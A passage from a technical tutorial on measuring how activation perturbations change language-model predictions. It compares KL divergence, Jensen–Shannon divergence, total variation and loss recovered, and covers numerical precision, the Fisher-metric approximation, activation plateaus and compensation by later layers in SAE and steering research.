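The order of the arguments in KL divergence varies across papers and software. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which tests SAEs on pruned models, puts the original distribution first. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* reverses the order, so computing KL(P‖Q) requires ln Q as the first argument and P as the second. A phrase such as "the KL between the perturbed and original models" could mean either order, so a paper should include the formula.

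### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero for equal distributions and ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, for distributions with no token in common. In the three-token example it is 0.022 nats, about a quarter of the KL. This ratio holds for any two distributions that are close together, so a JSD of 0.02 and a KL of 0.08 indicate about the same amount of change.

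Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is useful when a token is likely in one run and almost impossible in the other, because KL can then be arbitrarily large while JSD stays bounded. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used JSD in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* to study how hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends. The first token of a film title could have substantial probability in a conversation with such hints and almost none in a matched neutral conversation, or the reverse. At each layer, they copied an activation from the conversation with hints into the neutral one and measured how close the next-token distribution came to that of the conversation with hints. The choice of measure made little difference to their ranking of layers, as seven to nine of the top ten stayed the same when they used total variation or a symmetric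 version of KL instead.

Because JSD has an upper limit, it barely changes as a token's probability falls from small to nearly zero. In the example with P = (0.6, 0.4), reducing the second token's probability in Q from 0.001 to one in a million raises JSD only from 0.161 to 0.164 nats, but raises KL(P‖Q) from 2.09 to 4.85 nats. JSD suits comparisons in which a few extreme positions would otherwise dominate the average. For example, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) averages JSD over teacher-forced positions to measure how strongly an intervention affected a model's output. KL is better for detecting that a perturbation has made some tokens practically impossible.

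Total variation has the simplest interpretation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of tokens. In the three-token example it is 0.2, so the probability of any event, such as the next token being a verb, changes by at most 20 percentage points. If an experimenter coordinates the random draws from P and Q so that the two tokens match as often as possible, the total variation distance is the probability that they still differ.

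Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

A KL of 0.01 nats therefore limits the total variation to at most 0.07, and a KL of 0.1 nats limits it to at most 0.22. At 2 nats or more, the inequality is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. In the three-token example, the limit is 0.206 and the actual total variation is 0.2. The inequality also holds for averages over positions, so the mean total variation is at most the square root of half the mean KL.

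A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in ten billion and the other tokens share the difference in proportion, total variation is 0.01 but KL is 0.17 nats. Total variation is the better measure of how often the next sampled token would differ. It is less suitable for finding rare tokens that a perturbation has suppressed, because losing a token with probability 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to the total.

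### KL and the greedy choice

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which P and Q have the same most probable token. It is the relevant measure under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token.

KL and top-1 agreement can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the greedy choice, though the KL is only 0.0008 nats. Moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) has a KL of 0.226 nats, nearly 300 times as much, but leaves the greedy choice the same because the top token started with a much larger lead.

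When the lead is large, KL does provide a guarantee. Suppose the top token has probability 1 − ε under P, with ε below one half, and a different token leads under Q. The old leader can then have a probability of at most one half under Q, so total variation is at least ½ − ε, and Pinsker's inequality gives

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) derives this bound for a system that removes a document from the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. The bound applies equally to a changed activation. If the top token starts at 0.9, the greedy choice cannot change while the KL is below 0.32 nats. (The exact threshold is 0.37 nats, the KL when (0.9, 0.1) moves to an even split.) If the top token starts at 0.55, the bound is only 0.005 nats. The converse does not hold, because a distribution can change a great deal while its top token stays the same.

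Studies of low-precision arithmetic show how much the top token's lead over the runner-up matters in real models. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, in TinyLlama-1.1B on school mathematics problems. A typical logit changed by about 0.026, while the top token's lead averaged 0.70, and the first generated token was the same on all 100 prompts. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention. In BF16, the largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, and the greedy token changed on 8.0 per cent of prompts. In 32-bit arithmetic, every logit agreed to within 0.0001.

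Changed choices can also cancel out in a benchmark score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examines compressed models, including ones whose weights use fewer bits, and counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. Accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the original for most methods, but almost all of them produced a significant number of flips. Average KL correlated well with the share of flips. This is compatible with the two-token examples. KL does not determine whether the choice changes at any one position, but over many positions with a similar mix of leads, larger changes in the distribution overturn more choices.

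KL also does not show the direction in which predictions moved. Changing (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) makes the model less certain, and changing it to (0.93, 0.07) makes the model more certain, but both changes give a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models (2026)* cites a similar finding by Nikolić and colleagues, that KL tracks how much two models disagree but not the direction of the disagreement. Reporting the entropy of P and Q (each distribution's average surprise under itself) alongside KL would distinguish the two cases.

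### Change in next-token loss

If the next token in the text is y, the perturbation changes the loss at that position by ln P(y) − ln Q(y). Unlike the divergences, this change can be negative, in which case the perturbed model predicted the token better.

Because the loss uses only one token's probability, it can miss changes in the others. Suppose P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), Q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and the first token is correct. The loss is 0.69 nats in both runs, even though the other two tokens have swapped probabilities and KL is 0.416 nats.

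The exact relation between the two measures follows from the logit formula:

change in loss = KL(P‖Q) + Σᵢ P(i) · Δᵢ − Δ_y

The last two terms compare the average logit change under P with the change for the correct token. If the tokens are sampled from P, these terms cancel on average, and the mean change in loss equals the mean KL. On human-written text, they may not cancel. A perturbation can then improve some predictions and worsen others so that the average loss barely changes, even though every change in the predictions adds to the KL.

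A reconstruction may not need to preserve the probabilities of incorrect tokens. A model's preferences among these tokens may be partly accidental, in which case an SAE that discards them has lost nothing of interest. On this view, the loss is the better measure because it gives weight to the model's successful predictions.

This argument is strongest when the differences are small and spread over many unlikely tokens. It is weaker in the example above, where the two wrong tokens together have half the probability. Total variation there is 0.3, so the two models would write different tokens at least 30 per cent of the time. The argument also fails when the researcher is studying an error. If a reconstruction changes a model's confident false answer to a different, equally confident false answer, it has changed the behaviour being studied, but the loss might stay the same.

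The table compares the measures on the pairs used so far. The last column gives the rise in loss if the first token is the correct one.

| P | Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JSD | Total variation | Same top token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.20 | yes | 0.336 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.096 | 0.30 | yes | 0 |
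| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | no | 0.040 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 | 0.30 | yes | 0.405 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.999, 0.001) | 2.09 | 0.50 | 0.161 | 0.40 | yes | −0.510 |

In the last row, the perturbation almost eliminates a token that the original model would have chosen 40 per cent of the time, yet the loss falls by half a nat, which on its own would suggest an improvement.

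Loss is still the right measure of how much a perturbation reduces predictive ability, and it is easy to compare between papers. KL is better for measuring whether two runs behave alike. But a low average KL on ordinary text does not show how closely they match on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained with a modified method to SAEs trained on squared error as usual, using three pairs for GPT-2. On 2,048 passages of web text, the modified SAE in every pair had a KL 1 to 3 per cent lower. On a task that required choosing the right name, it reproduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names less accurately in every pair.

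### Loss recovered

A rise in loss of 0.1 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much the activation matters to the model. Loss recovered therefore expresses the loss relative to the damage from deleting the activation. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, define it with zero ablation as the deletion:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_original)

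A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the average loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it is no better than a vector of zeros.

Suppose the loss is 2 nats in the original model, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with the activation deleted. Loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 91 per cent, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 1 nat. That rise lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 63 per cent, from 0.135 to 0.050. Even a score of 99 per cent would allow a rise of 0.11 nats, which is more than the 0.089 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for their Llama-3.1-8B SAE.

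The score is misleadingly high because deletion does so much damage. The later layers normally receive nothing like a vector of zeros, so a reconstruction can easily do better. With a milder deletion, such as replacing each activation with the dataset mean, the loss might be 5 nats instead of 13, and the same reconstruction would then score 67 per cent. Massive activations make the problem worse. When Sun and colleagues set only those few entries to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite. With an infinite deletion loss, any reconstruction with a finite loss would score 100 per cent.

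Methods are also hard to tell apart when their scores are all high. *C²R* (2026), which proposes an addition to SAE training, reports full loss recovery (a score of 1 or more) for all but one of the SAE types it tests. A score above 1 means that the model predicts the text better with the reconstruction than with its own activation. A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a score above 1 does not show that the reconstruction is faithful.

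*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* also defines a KL score, which replaces the losses with divergences:

KL score = 1 − KL(P‖Q_reconstructed) / KL(P‖Q_deleted)

This version responds to changes in all tokens, but it still divides by the damage from deletion. Both scores are most useful for comparing reconstructions of the same activations in the same model, where the denominator is constant. The denominator changes between layers or models, so a higher score may only mean that deletion did more damage. Reporting the three losses, or the two divergences, lets readers calculate the score and also see the absolute change.

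### Computing KL accurately

For small perturbations, KL is the sum of much larger terms that nearly cancel. For the distributions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the two terms are 0.0204 and −0.0196, which sum to 0.0008. Rounding to BF16 can change the log-probabilities in this example by up to 0.002, more than twice the KL.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares the outputs of the same weights run in two different ways. The true mean KL between such runs was about 10⁻¹⁰ nats in 32-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10⁻⁵ in FP16 and 10⁻³ in BF16. PyTorch's KL functions could not measure any of these values when they worked in the same precision as the model, and could return negative results. Computing the KL of the 16-bit runs in 32-bit precision reduced the error to below 0.1 per cent. The test covered one model and one text, but the error comes from arithmetic cancellation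 that will occur in any model.

The remedy is to convert the logits to 32-bit floating point (float32), then apply log-softmax and compute the sum from the resulting log-probabilities. Converting after a 16-bit log-softmax is too late because the log-probabilities have already been rounded. The conversion also doesn't undo rounding inside the model. A KL of 0.001 nats between two BF16 runs could come entirely from a difference in batch size or attention code, so both runs should use the same settings. The KL between the original run and an unperturbed repeat with the perturbed run's settings measures this background difference.

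By default, PyTorch divides the summed KL divergence by the total number of entries in the array, including the vocabulary dimension. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the result is 128,000 times too small. The documentation recommends the "batchmean" option, which divides only by the length of the array's first dimension. If the array holds 8 passages of 128 positions, this gives the average KL per passage, which is 128 times the average per token. Merging the passage and position dimensions first gives the average per token.

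Sometimes a researcher has only the log-probabilities of tokens that the model sampled. The average of ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over tokens sampled from P is then an unbiased estimate of KL(P‖Q), but a noisy one. In the near-tied pair each token gives about 0.04 or −0.04, fifty times the true value of 0.0008. A common alternative in reinforcement learning adds a term whose expected value is zero:

Q(y)/P(y) − 1 − ln( Q(y)/P(y) )

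This is never negative in exact arithmetic, and both tokens in the example now give about 0.0008. It still subtracts nearly equal numbers when the runs are close, so it needs high precision too.

### Truncated distributions

Storing a full distribution for every position takes a lot of space. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of how far compressed models depart from their originals, gives figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes per position, while the 60 most probable tokens take 480 bytes. The study favours keeping only the top k tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, arguing that the model would never sample the rest.

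Individually those tokens may be negligible, but their combined probability may not be. Let h be the share of P that falls on the retained tokens, the head, with the rest forming the tail. Full KL then splits into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(head against tail) + h · KL(within head) + (1 − h) · KL(within tail)

The first part compares how P and Q divide their probability between head and tail. Rescaling the head to sum to one discards this part and the divergence within the tail, leaving only the divergence within the head.

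Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, illustrate what truncated KL misses with a twelve-token vocabulary from which four tokens are retained. In both distributions the rescaled probabilities of the four are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the truncated KL is zero. But the other eight tokens, the tail, have a total probability of 0.2 in one distribution and 0.6 in the other, and the full KL is 0.335 nats. They found the same problem in training. A Llama-3.2-1B student that learned from the rescaled top 256 tokens of a larger Llama ended with 7.8 per cent of its probability in the tail, compared with 2.2 per cent for the teacher and 4.7 per cent for a student trained on the full vocabulary.

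A simple correction, which Zucchet and Linderman call a tail bucket, treats the remaining tokens as one extra token. This restores the first part of the sum and gives the correct 0.335 nats in the twelve-token example. It still misses changes within the tail, so the result is never higher than the full KL. How much it misses depends on the perturbation. In the high-divergence samples that Yan and colleagues inspected, 20 tokens, mostly the first pieces of film titles, accounted for over 90 per cent of the JSD.

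Perturbation experiments can often avoid truncation. If both runs are available at once, the researcher can compute the full KL for a few hundred positions at a time and keep only the result. Otherwise, the researcher need only store the vector that the final normalization outputs and the unembedding matrix multiplies, since the logits can be recomputed from it exactly. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that this vector takes 8,192 bytes per position for Qwen3-8B, compared with 303,872 for all the logits. The original and perturbed runs use the same unembedding matrix, so only one copy is needed.

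### Temperature and zero probabilities

Many applications divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, so KL depends on T. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), KL is 0.226 nats at T = 1, 0.085 at T = 2 and 0.312 at T = 0.5. The near-tied pair is more sensitive, and lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises its KL from 0.0008 to 0.079 nats. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and the KL of any pair with different top tokens grows without limit. T = 1 is the sensible default for comparing reconstructions, but if the question concerns text sampled at another temperature, KL should be computed at that temperature. A report should state the temperature in either case.

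KL(P‖Q) is infinite if any token has positive probability under P but zero under Q. This can happen when a sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable. Researchers usually avoid the problem by computing KL before applying the rule. If they want the comparison to include the rule's effect, they can use JSD or total variation, which remain finite.

Rounding alone can also produce zeros. In FP16, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A token whose logit is 18 below the highest therefore gets a probability of zero. Its logarithm is minus infinity, and multiplying that by zero makes the whole average undefined. Log-softmax avoids this by subtracting the logarithm of the softmax's denominator from each logit, without computing the probability first. Some code instead adds a small constant such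 as 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability. That prevents the error but caps each token's surprise, which hides the most complete suppressions. If the model itself assigns a logit of minus infinity to forbidden tokens in both runs, those tokens should contribute zero to the sum.

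## How a change in an activation becomes a change in the output

Two perturbations of the same length that leave x′ at the same angle to x can still differ greatly in KL. Lee and Heimersheim saw this in GPT-2 small with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output distribution rather than the activation. Reconstructions from these SAEs generally lay far from the original activation but had a low KL. When Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation further along the error direction, KL stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. The error directions of conventional SAEs behaved much more like random directions matched to the statistics of real activations. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction and is far from proportional to its size.

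### The approximation for small changes

Let δ = x′ − x be the change in the activation. The layers after x, the final normalization and the unembedding together turn x into logits. Their Jacobian J is a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate of x. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that coordinate changes. For a small δ, the change in the logits is therefore

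Δ ≈ Jδ

The exact formula for KL in terms of the logit change was

KL(P‖Q) = ln( Σᵢ P(i) · exp(Δᵢ) ) − Σᵢ P(i) · Δᵢ

Write m for the average logit change, Σᵢ P(i)Δᵢ, and s for the average squared change, Σᵢ P(i)Δᵢ². For small Δᵢ, exp(Δᵢ) ≈ 1 + Δᵢ + ½Δᵢ², so the sum inside the logarithm is about 1 + m + ½s. Since ln(1 + u) ≈ u − ½u² for small u, the logarithm is about m + ½s − ½m², leaving out terms of third order and higher. Subtracting m gives

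KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½(s − m²)

The quantity s − m² is the variance of the logit change under P. In matrix form it is ΔᵀFΔ, where p is the vector of probabilities P(i) and

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Its diagonal entries are P(i)(1 − P(i)), and its other entries are −P(i)P(j). Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

The first-order term m must cancel in the subtraction because KL is zero at δ = 0 and never negative. If its slope there were non-zero, a small step in one direction would make it negative. The curvature of the layers also has no effect at second order, because a second-order correction to Δ changes KL only at third order.

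*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for steering and calls the combined matrix G = JᵀFJ the pullback Fisher metric. It replaces ordinary squared length with one that weights each direction by how much it affects the prediction.

### A worked example at the logits

Take p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and change the logits directly, so that J plays no part. Raising the first logit by 0.1 gives

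½ × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.00105 nats

The exact value is 0.00104 nats. Raising the third logit by the same amount gives ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.00045 nats, less than half as much. Raising all three by 0.1 gives 0, even though that change is longer than the other two. Across all logit changes of length 0.1, the approximate KL ranges from 0 to 0.0017 nats.

The Jacobian usually widens this range. Suppose two perturbations have the same length and are both perpendicular to x. The perturbed activations are then the same distance from x and have the same cosine similarity to it. But if one perturbation moves the logits ten times as far as the other in the same direction, its KL is a hundred times as large. Cosine similarity and distance don't depend on J or F, so they can't measure this difference.

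The formula also gives the average KL for a perturbation in a uniformly random direction. If x has d coordinates and δ has length r, this average is about r²/(2d) times the sum of G's eigenvalues, while the KL in the most sensitive direction is r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. If only one direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space affected the output, a step along it would produce 768 times the average KL of a random step of the same length. A uniformly random direction can therefore be a very lenient comparison.

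Real models are less extreme, but their response still depends strongly on the direction of the perturbation. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report that the KL response was up to about 70 times larger in the most responsive direction they tried than in the least responsive. That range includes perturbations too large for the approximation to hold.

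Wang and colleagues tested whether G is useful for choosing a steering direction. They wanted to change the form of a verb, for instance from "run" to "runs", while changing the probabilities of other tokens as little as possible. Let q be the direction along which the verb score rises fastest per unit of ordinary length. Under the approximation, the perturbation that raises the score by a given amount with the least change in the output points along G⁻¹q instead. G has no ordinary inverse, so they first add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

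They compared this method with a version that gives all directions equal weight, adjusting both to produce the same change in verb form. The simpler version had higher KL over the unrelated tokens, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. For the two larger models, the comparison covered only early and middle layers. The simpler version did better in about 30 per cent of the Llama cases, so G improves on ordinary length but is an imperfect guide to individual prompts.

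Automatic differentiation can compute Jδ for a single perturbation δ without building all of J. Half the variance of the entries of Jδ under P is the approximate KL, and this method avoids the cancellation errors that affect the exact formula when KL is tiny. Building all of J, which would show the effect of every direction at once, takes thousands of such computations in an 8-billion-parameter model.

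### Insensitive directions

Some directions have little or no effect on the prediction because of the softmax. Any δ that shifts all the logits equally gives a KL of zero in the approximation. Unlikely tokens also contribute almost nothing. For example, raising the logit of a token with probability one in a million by 1 gives a KL of less than one millionth of a nat.

If only ten tokens had non-zero probability, F would have rank nine. At most nine independent directions in Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation could then affect the prediction to first order. Real distributions give every token some probability, but most of it usually falls on a few tokens, so most of the sensitivity lies in a small number of directions.

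Sensitivity also depends on how confident the prediction is. With two equally likely tokens, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00125 nats. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the same change gives 0.000005 nats, 250 times less. Uncertain positions can therefore dominate the average KL over a text, even if the perturbation changes the logits by the same amount at every position.

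The analysis so far covers the prediction at one position. Attention can carry the change to later positions, so a change along a direction that has no effect on the next-token prediction can still affect the prediction twenty words later. Each position has its own J and F, and the total KL depends on the sum of the G matrices across positions.

Normalization creates further insensitive directions. After the last layer, the model divides the residual vector x by a measure of its size, so doubling x at that point leaves the prediction unchanged, except for the tiny effect of a constant that prevents division by zero. The KL is essentially 0 and the cosine is 1, but the normalized squared error is 1, the same as for replacing x with zeros.

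Doubling x at an earlier layer does change the output. The later attention and feed-forward blocks normalize their inputs, so they initially add about as much to the stream as before, and their output becomes a smaller share of the total. In models such as GPT-2, whose normalization also subtracts the mean, adding the same number to every entry of x has no effect at any layer, because the normalization in each later block and the final normalization both remove that number.

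### Where the approximation fails

Even at the logits, the quadratic formula can rank large changes in the wrong order. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) again, raising the first logit by 5 gives an approximate KL of 2.63 nats, but the exact value is 1.15. Raising the third logit by 5 gives an approximate KL of 1.13 nats, but the exact value is 2.26. The first change therefore has more than twice the KL of the second under the approximation, when its exact KL is only about half as large.

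Exact KL stops growing quadratically once one token dominates the perturbed distribution Q. If the perturbation keeps raising the logit of a token with original probability P(i), KL eventually grows by 1 − P(i) nats for each unit added to the logit. This is 0.3 nats for a token with an original probability of 0.7, and 0.9 nats for one with an original probability of 0.1. A KL curve can therefore start flat, bend upwards and then become straight purely because of the softmax.

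The layers between x and the logits also add error, because J is valid only near the original activation. Moving the activation a short distance in some direction can have almost no effect on the output even though moving it further has a large effect, as with the end-to-end SAEs, and measuring G at x does not reveal this.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gave early evidence that later layers suppress moderate perturbations. They ran GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 10-token passages from OpenWebText. At the last position, they rotated the activation after the first layer towards a random target, keeping its length constant. KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

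A rotation of 40 degrees is a large change in the activation itself. It lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.77 and moves the activation by 68 per cent of its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the region where the output changes little an activation plateau. For comparison, they applied the same perturbations to random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the KL divergence rose immediately.

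They proposed error correction as an explanation. On this account, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another, and the later layers have learned to suppress small interference. A random perturbation spreads over many features and changes each one too little to pass the threshold. They presented this as an interim result and warned that trivial explanations remained possible.

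KL curves may start flat because of the shape of KL itself, since even a quadratic curve starts flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) changed the vector just before the unembedding in equal steps. The KL curves still looked step-like, even though no later layers remained to correct the change.

A two-token example reproduces the effect. The tokens start with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the first token's logit falls in steps of 2. KL is 0.04 nats after the first step, 0.39 after the second, 1.55 after the third and 3.35 after the fourth. The logit falls by the same amount each time, but the KL curve looks like a plateau followed by a steep rise. A KL plateau alone is therefore not evidence of error correction inside the network.

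Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison with random vectors is evidence that the effect isn't purely an artefact of KL, because both curves used KL. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model may make more confident predictions from real activations than from random ones. A better test measures the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed residual streams at a late layer, before the softmax. If the intervening layers were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

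Giglemiani and colleagues used this distance for their main results, again in GPT-2 small. They still found larger plateaus around real activations than around random vectors or synthetic activations assembled from SAE directions. But the plateaus were less flat than in the KL curves. The distance usually rose steadily from the start and then more steeply. When they moved one real activation all the way to another, the steepest rise came about halfway on average.

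Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They interpolated linearly between the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output distance stayed nearly flat, jumped and became flat again, as if each intermediate vector had come from one prompt or the other. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance in the smallest Qwen2 model grew almost linearly.

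Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights had almost no jumps. The regions therefore appear to result from training, not from the architecture alone. The team mentions similar results for several other model families, but not for Gemma.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

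Researchers later found related behaviour in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied Gemma-2-9B and five models from other families. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the distance at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold.

They also tested whether any quadratic formula could describe where the plateau ends. They took pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, each computed as the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Then they rotated the activation towards each direction alone and towards mixtures of the two. They described the threshold with the equation

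(a/a₀)ᵏ + (b/b₀)ᵏ = 1

where a and b are the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the sizes needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone. A quadratic response gives k = 2. A higher k means that the model responds more strongly to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

In Gemma-2-9B, k averaged 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. The value for concept directions stayed above 2 in all six models, and also when the team measured the response as KL. The departure from 2 is modest, since an even mixture needs a perturbation only about 6 per cent larger at k = 2.42 than at k = 2. But it means that no single matrix G, even one fitted to the data, exactly describes the model's response at this distance.

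The error-correction account predicts this result, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also give other explanations. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training. They could also arise because real activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and later layers move nearby vectors back towards it.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved a vector around a circle through two activations and measured how far the output of a block of later layers moved per degree. The output moved slowly near each real activation, but usually passed through a stretch of fast movement between two of them, which they call a barrier. Synthetic activations with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them. The softmax cannot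 have caused the pattern, because the team measured vectors rather than probabilities.

The barriers also matter for steering. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to activations of Llama 3.1 8B on English text to make the next token Chinese. They compared a single strength for every token, tuned on separate text, with a strength chosen for each token so that the steered activation landed in the slow region beyond the barrier. On English web text with greedy decoding, choosing the strength for each token lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent. (The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.) The improvement supports the idea that crossing a barrier changes the output, although the tuned fixed strength already achieved most of the effect.

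Measuring sensitivity requires more than one perturbation size. KL can be nearly zero at a small size and rise sharply at twice that size, and a large KL beyond a barrier is a poor guide to the effect of small errors. Plotting KL and late-layer distance over several sizes shows both the effect of small errors and any sharp rise in that range. The sizes should include the length of the actual reconstruction error or steering vector.

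### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also offset a change by producing different outputs. Researchers call this self-repair when it follows the removal of a component. In GPT-2 small, for example, a backup attention head partly replaces a removed head.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a form of correction also occurs in unperturbed models. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between these vectors averaged about −0.2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Independent random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so results on compensation in GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

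Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next layer's response by multiplying the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. As the factor increased, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in early layers, and so replaced part of it. They caution that removal puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism.

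The correction affects some directions much more than others. If a small change δ enters a layer and the layer adds λδ to it, the change leaves the layer as (1 + λ)δ. Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ in Llama 3.1 8B for the fifty directions along which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 per cent of its variance. Where the correction was active, the values of λ clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and around 0.5, which amplifies it by half. Where the correction was inactive, they clustered around 0.

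A direction with λ = −1 is insensitive according to G, because J includes the response of every later layer. But G does not show whether no later layer uses the direction or the next layer cancels it. This difference is crucial for finding out what a component does, although a small reconstruction error gives the same output in both cases.

Even partial compensation by later layers can make KL look negligible, because KL grows roughly with the square of the logit change. In the example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), if a component adds 2 to the first logit, removing it gives a KL of 0.47 nats when nothing compensates. KL falls by 94 per cent, to 0.028 nats, if later layers restore three-quarters of the lost logit. The researcher could then dismiss a component that normally has a large effect on the prediction.

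When a perturbation leaves the KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs close to zero, comparing the two residual streams after each later layer helps to show why. If the difference between the streams persists to the last layer, the final prediction is insensitive to the perturbation's direction. If the difference shrinks along the way, later layers have cancelled it. If it changes direction without shrinking, later layers may have added a vector that restores the prediction but not the original activation.

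The researcher can also hold the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward blocks at their values from the original run. The change δ then reaches the final normalization unaltered, and the resulting KL measures its direct effect. If the KL is large with the blocks held fixed but small in the ordinary perturbed run, this indicates that later blocks compensate for the change. If both KLs are small, the activation may be unused, or it may act through later layers whose responses offset one another. The researcher can test the second possibility by removing the suspected backup components along with the original one.

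## Choosing controls and summarizing the results

Whether a KL of 0.05 nats is a good result depends on the perturbation. It could come from a large error in directions that have little effect on later layers, or from a small error in directions that have a large effect.

Published KL values are also on different scales. *Breaking the Block* (2025), a study of SAEs for chat models, reports values for Qwen2.5-0.5B between about 0.002 and 0.000002, depending on the training method. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports values between 83 and 659 for five kinds of SAE, which are probably sums over many positions. An average of several hundred nats per token would mean that the original model's likely tokens had become practically impossible, yet the paper also reports that ScopeSAE's reconstructions, with a KL of 495, lowered the next-token loss. The smallest value, 0.000002 nats, is less than 16-bit rounding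 alone can produce, so it is meaningful only if the whole run used higher precision.

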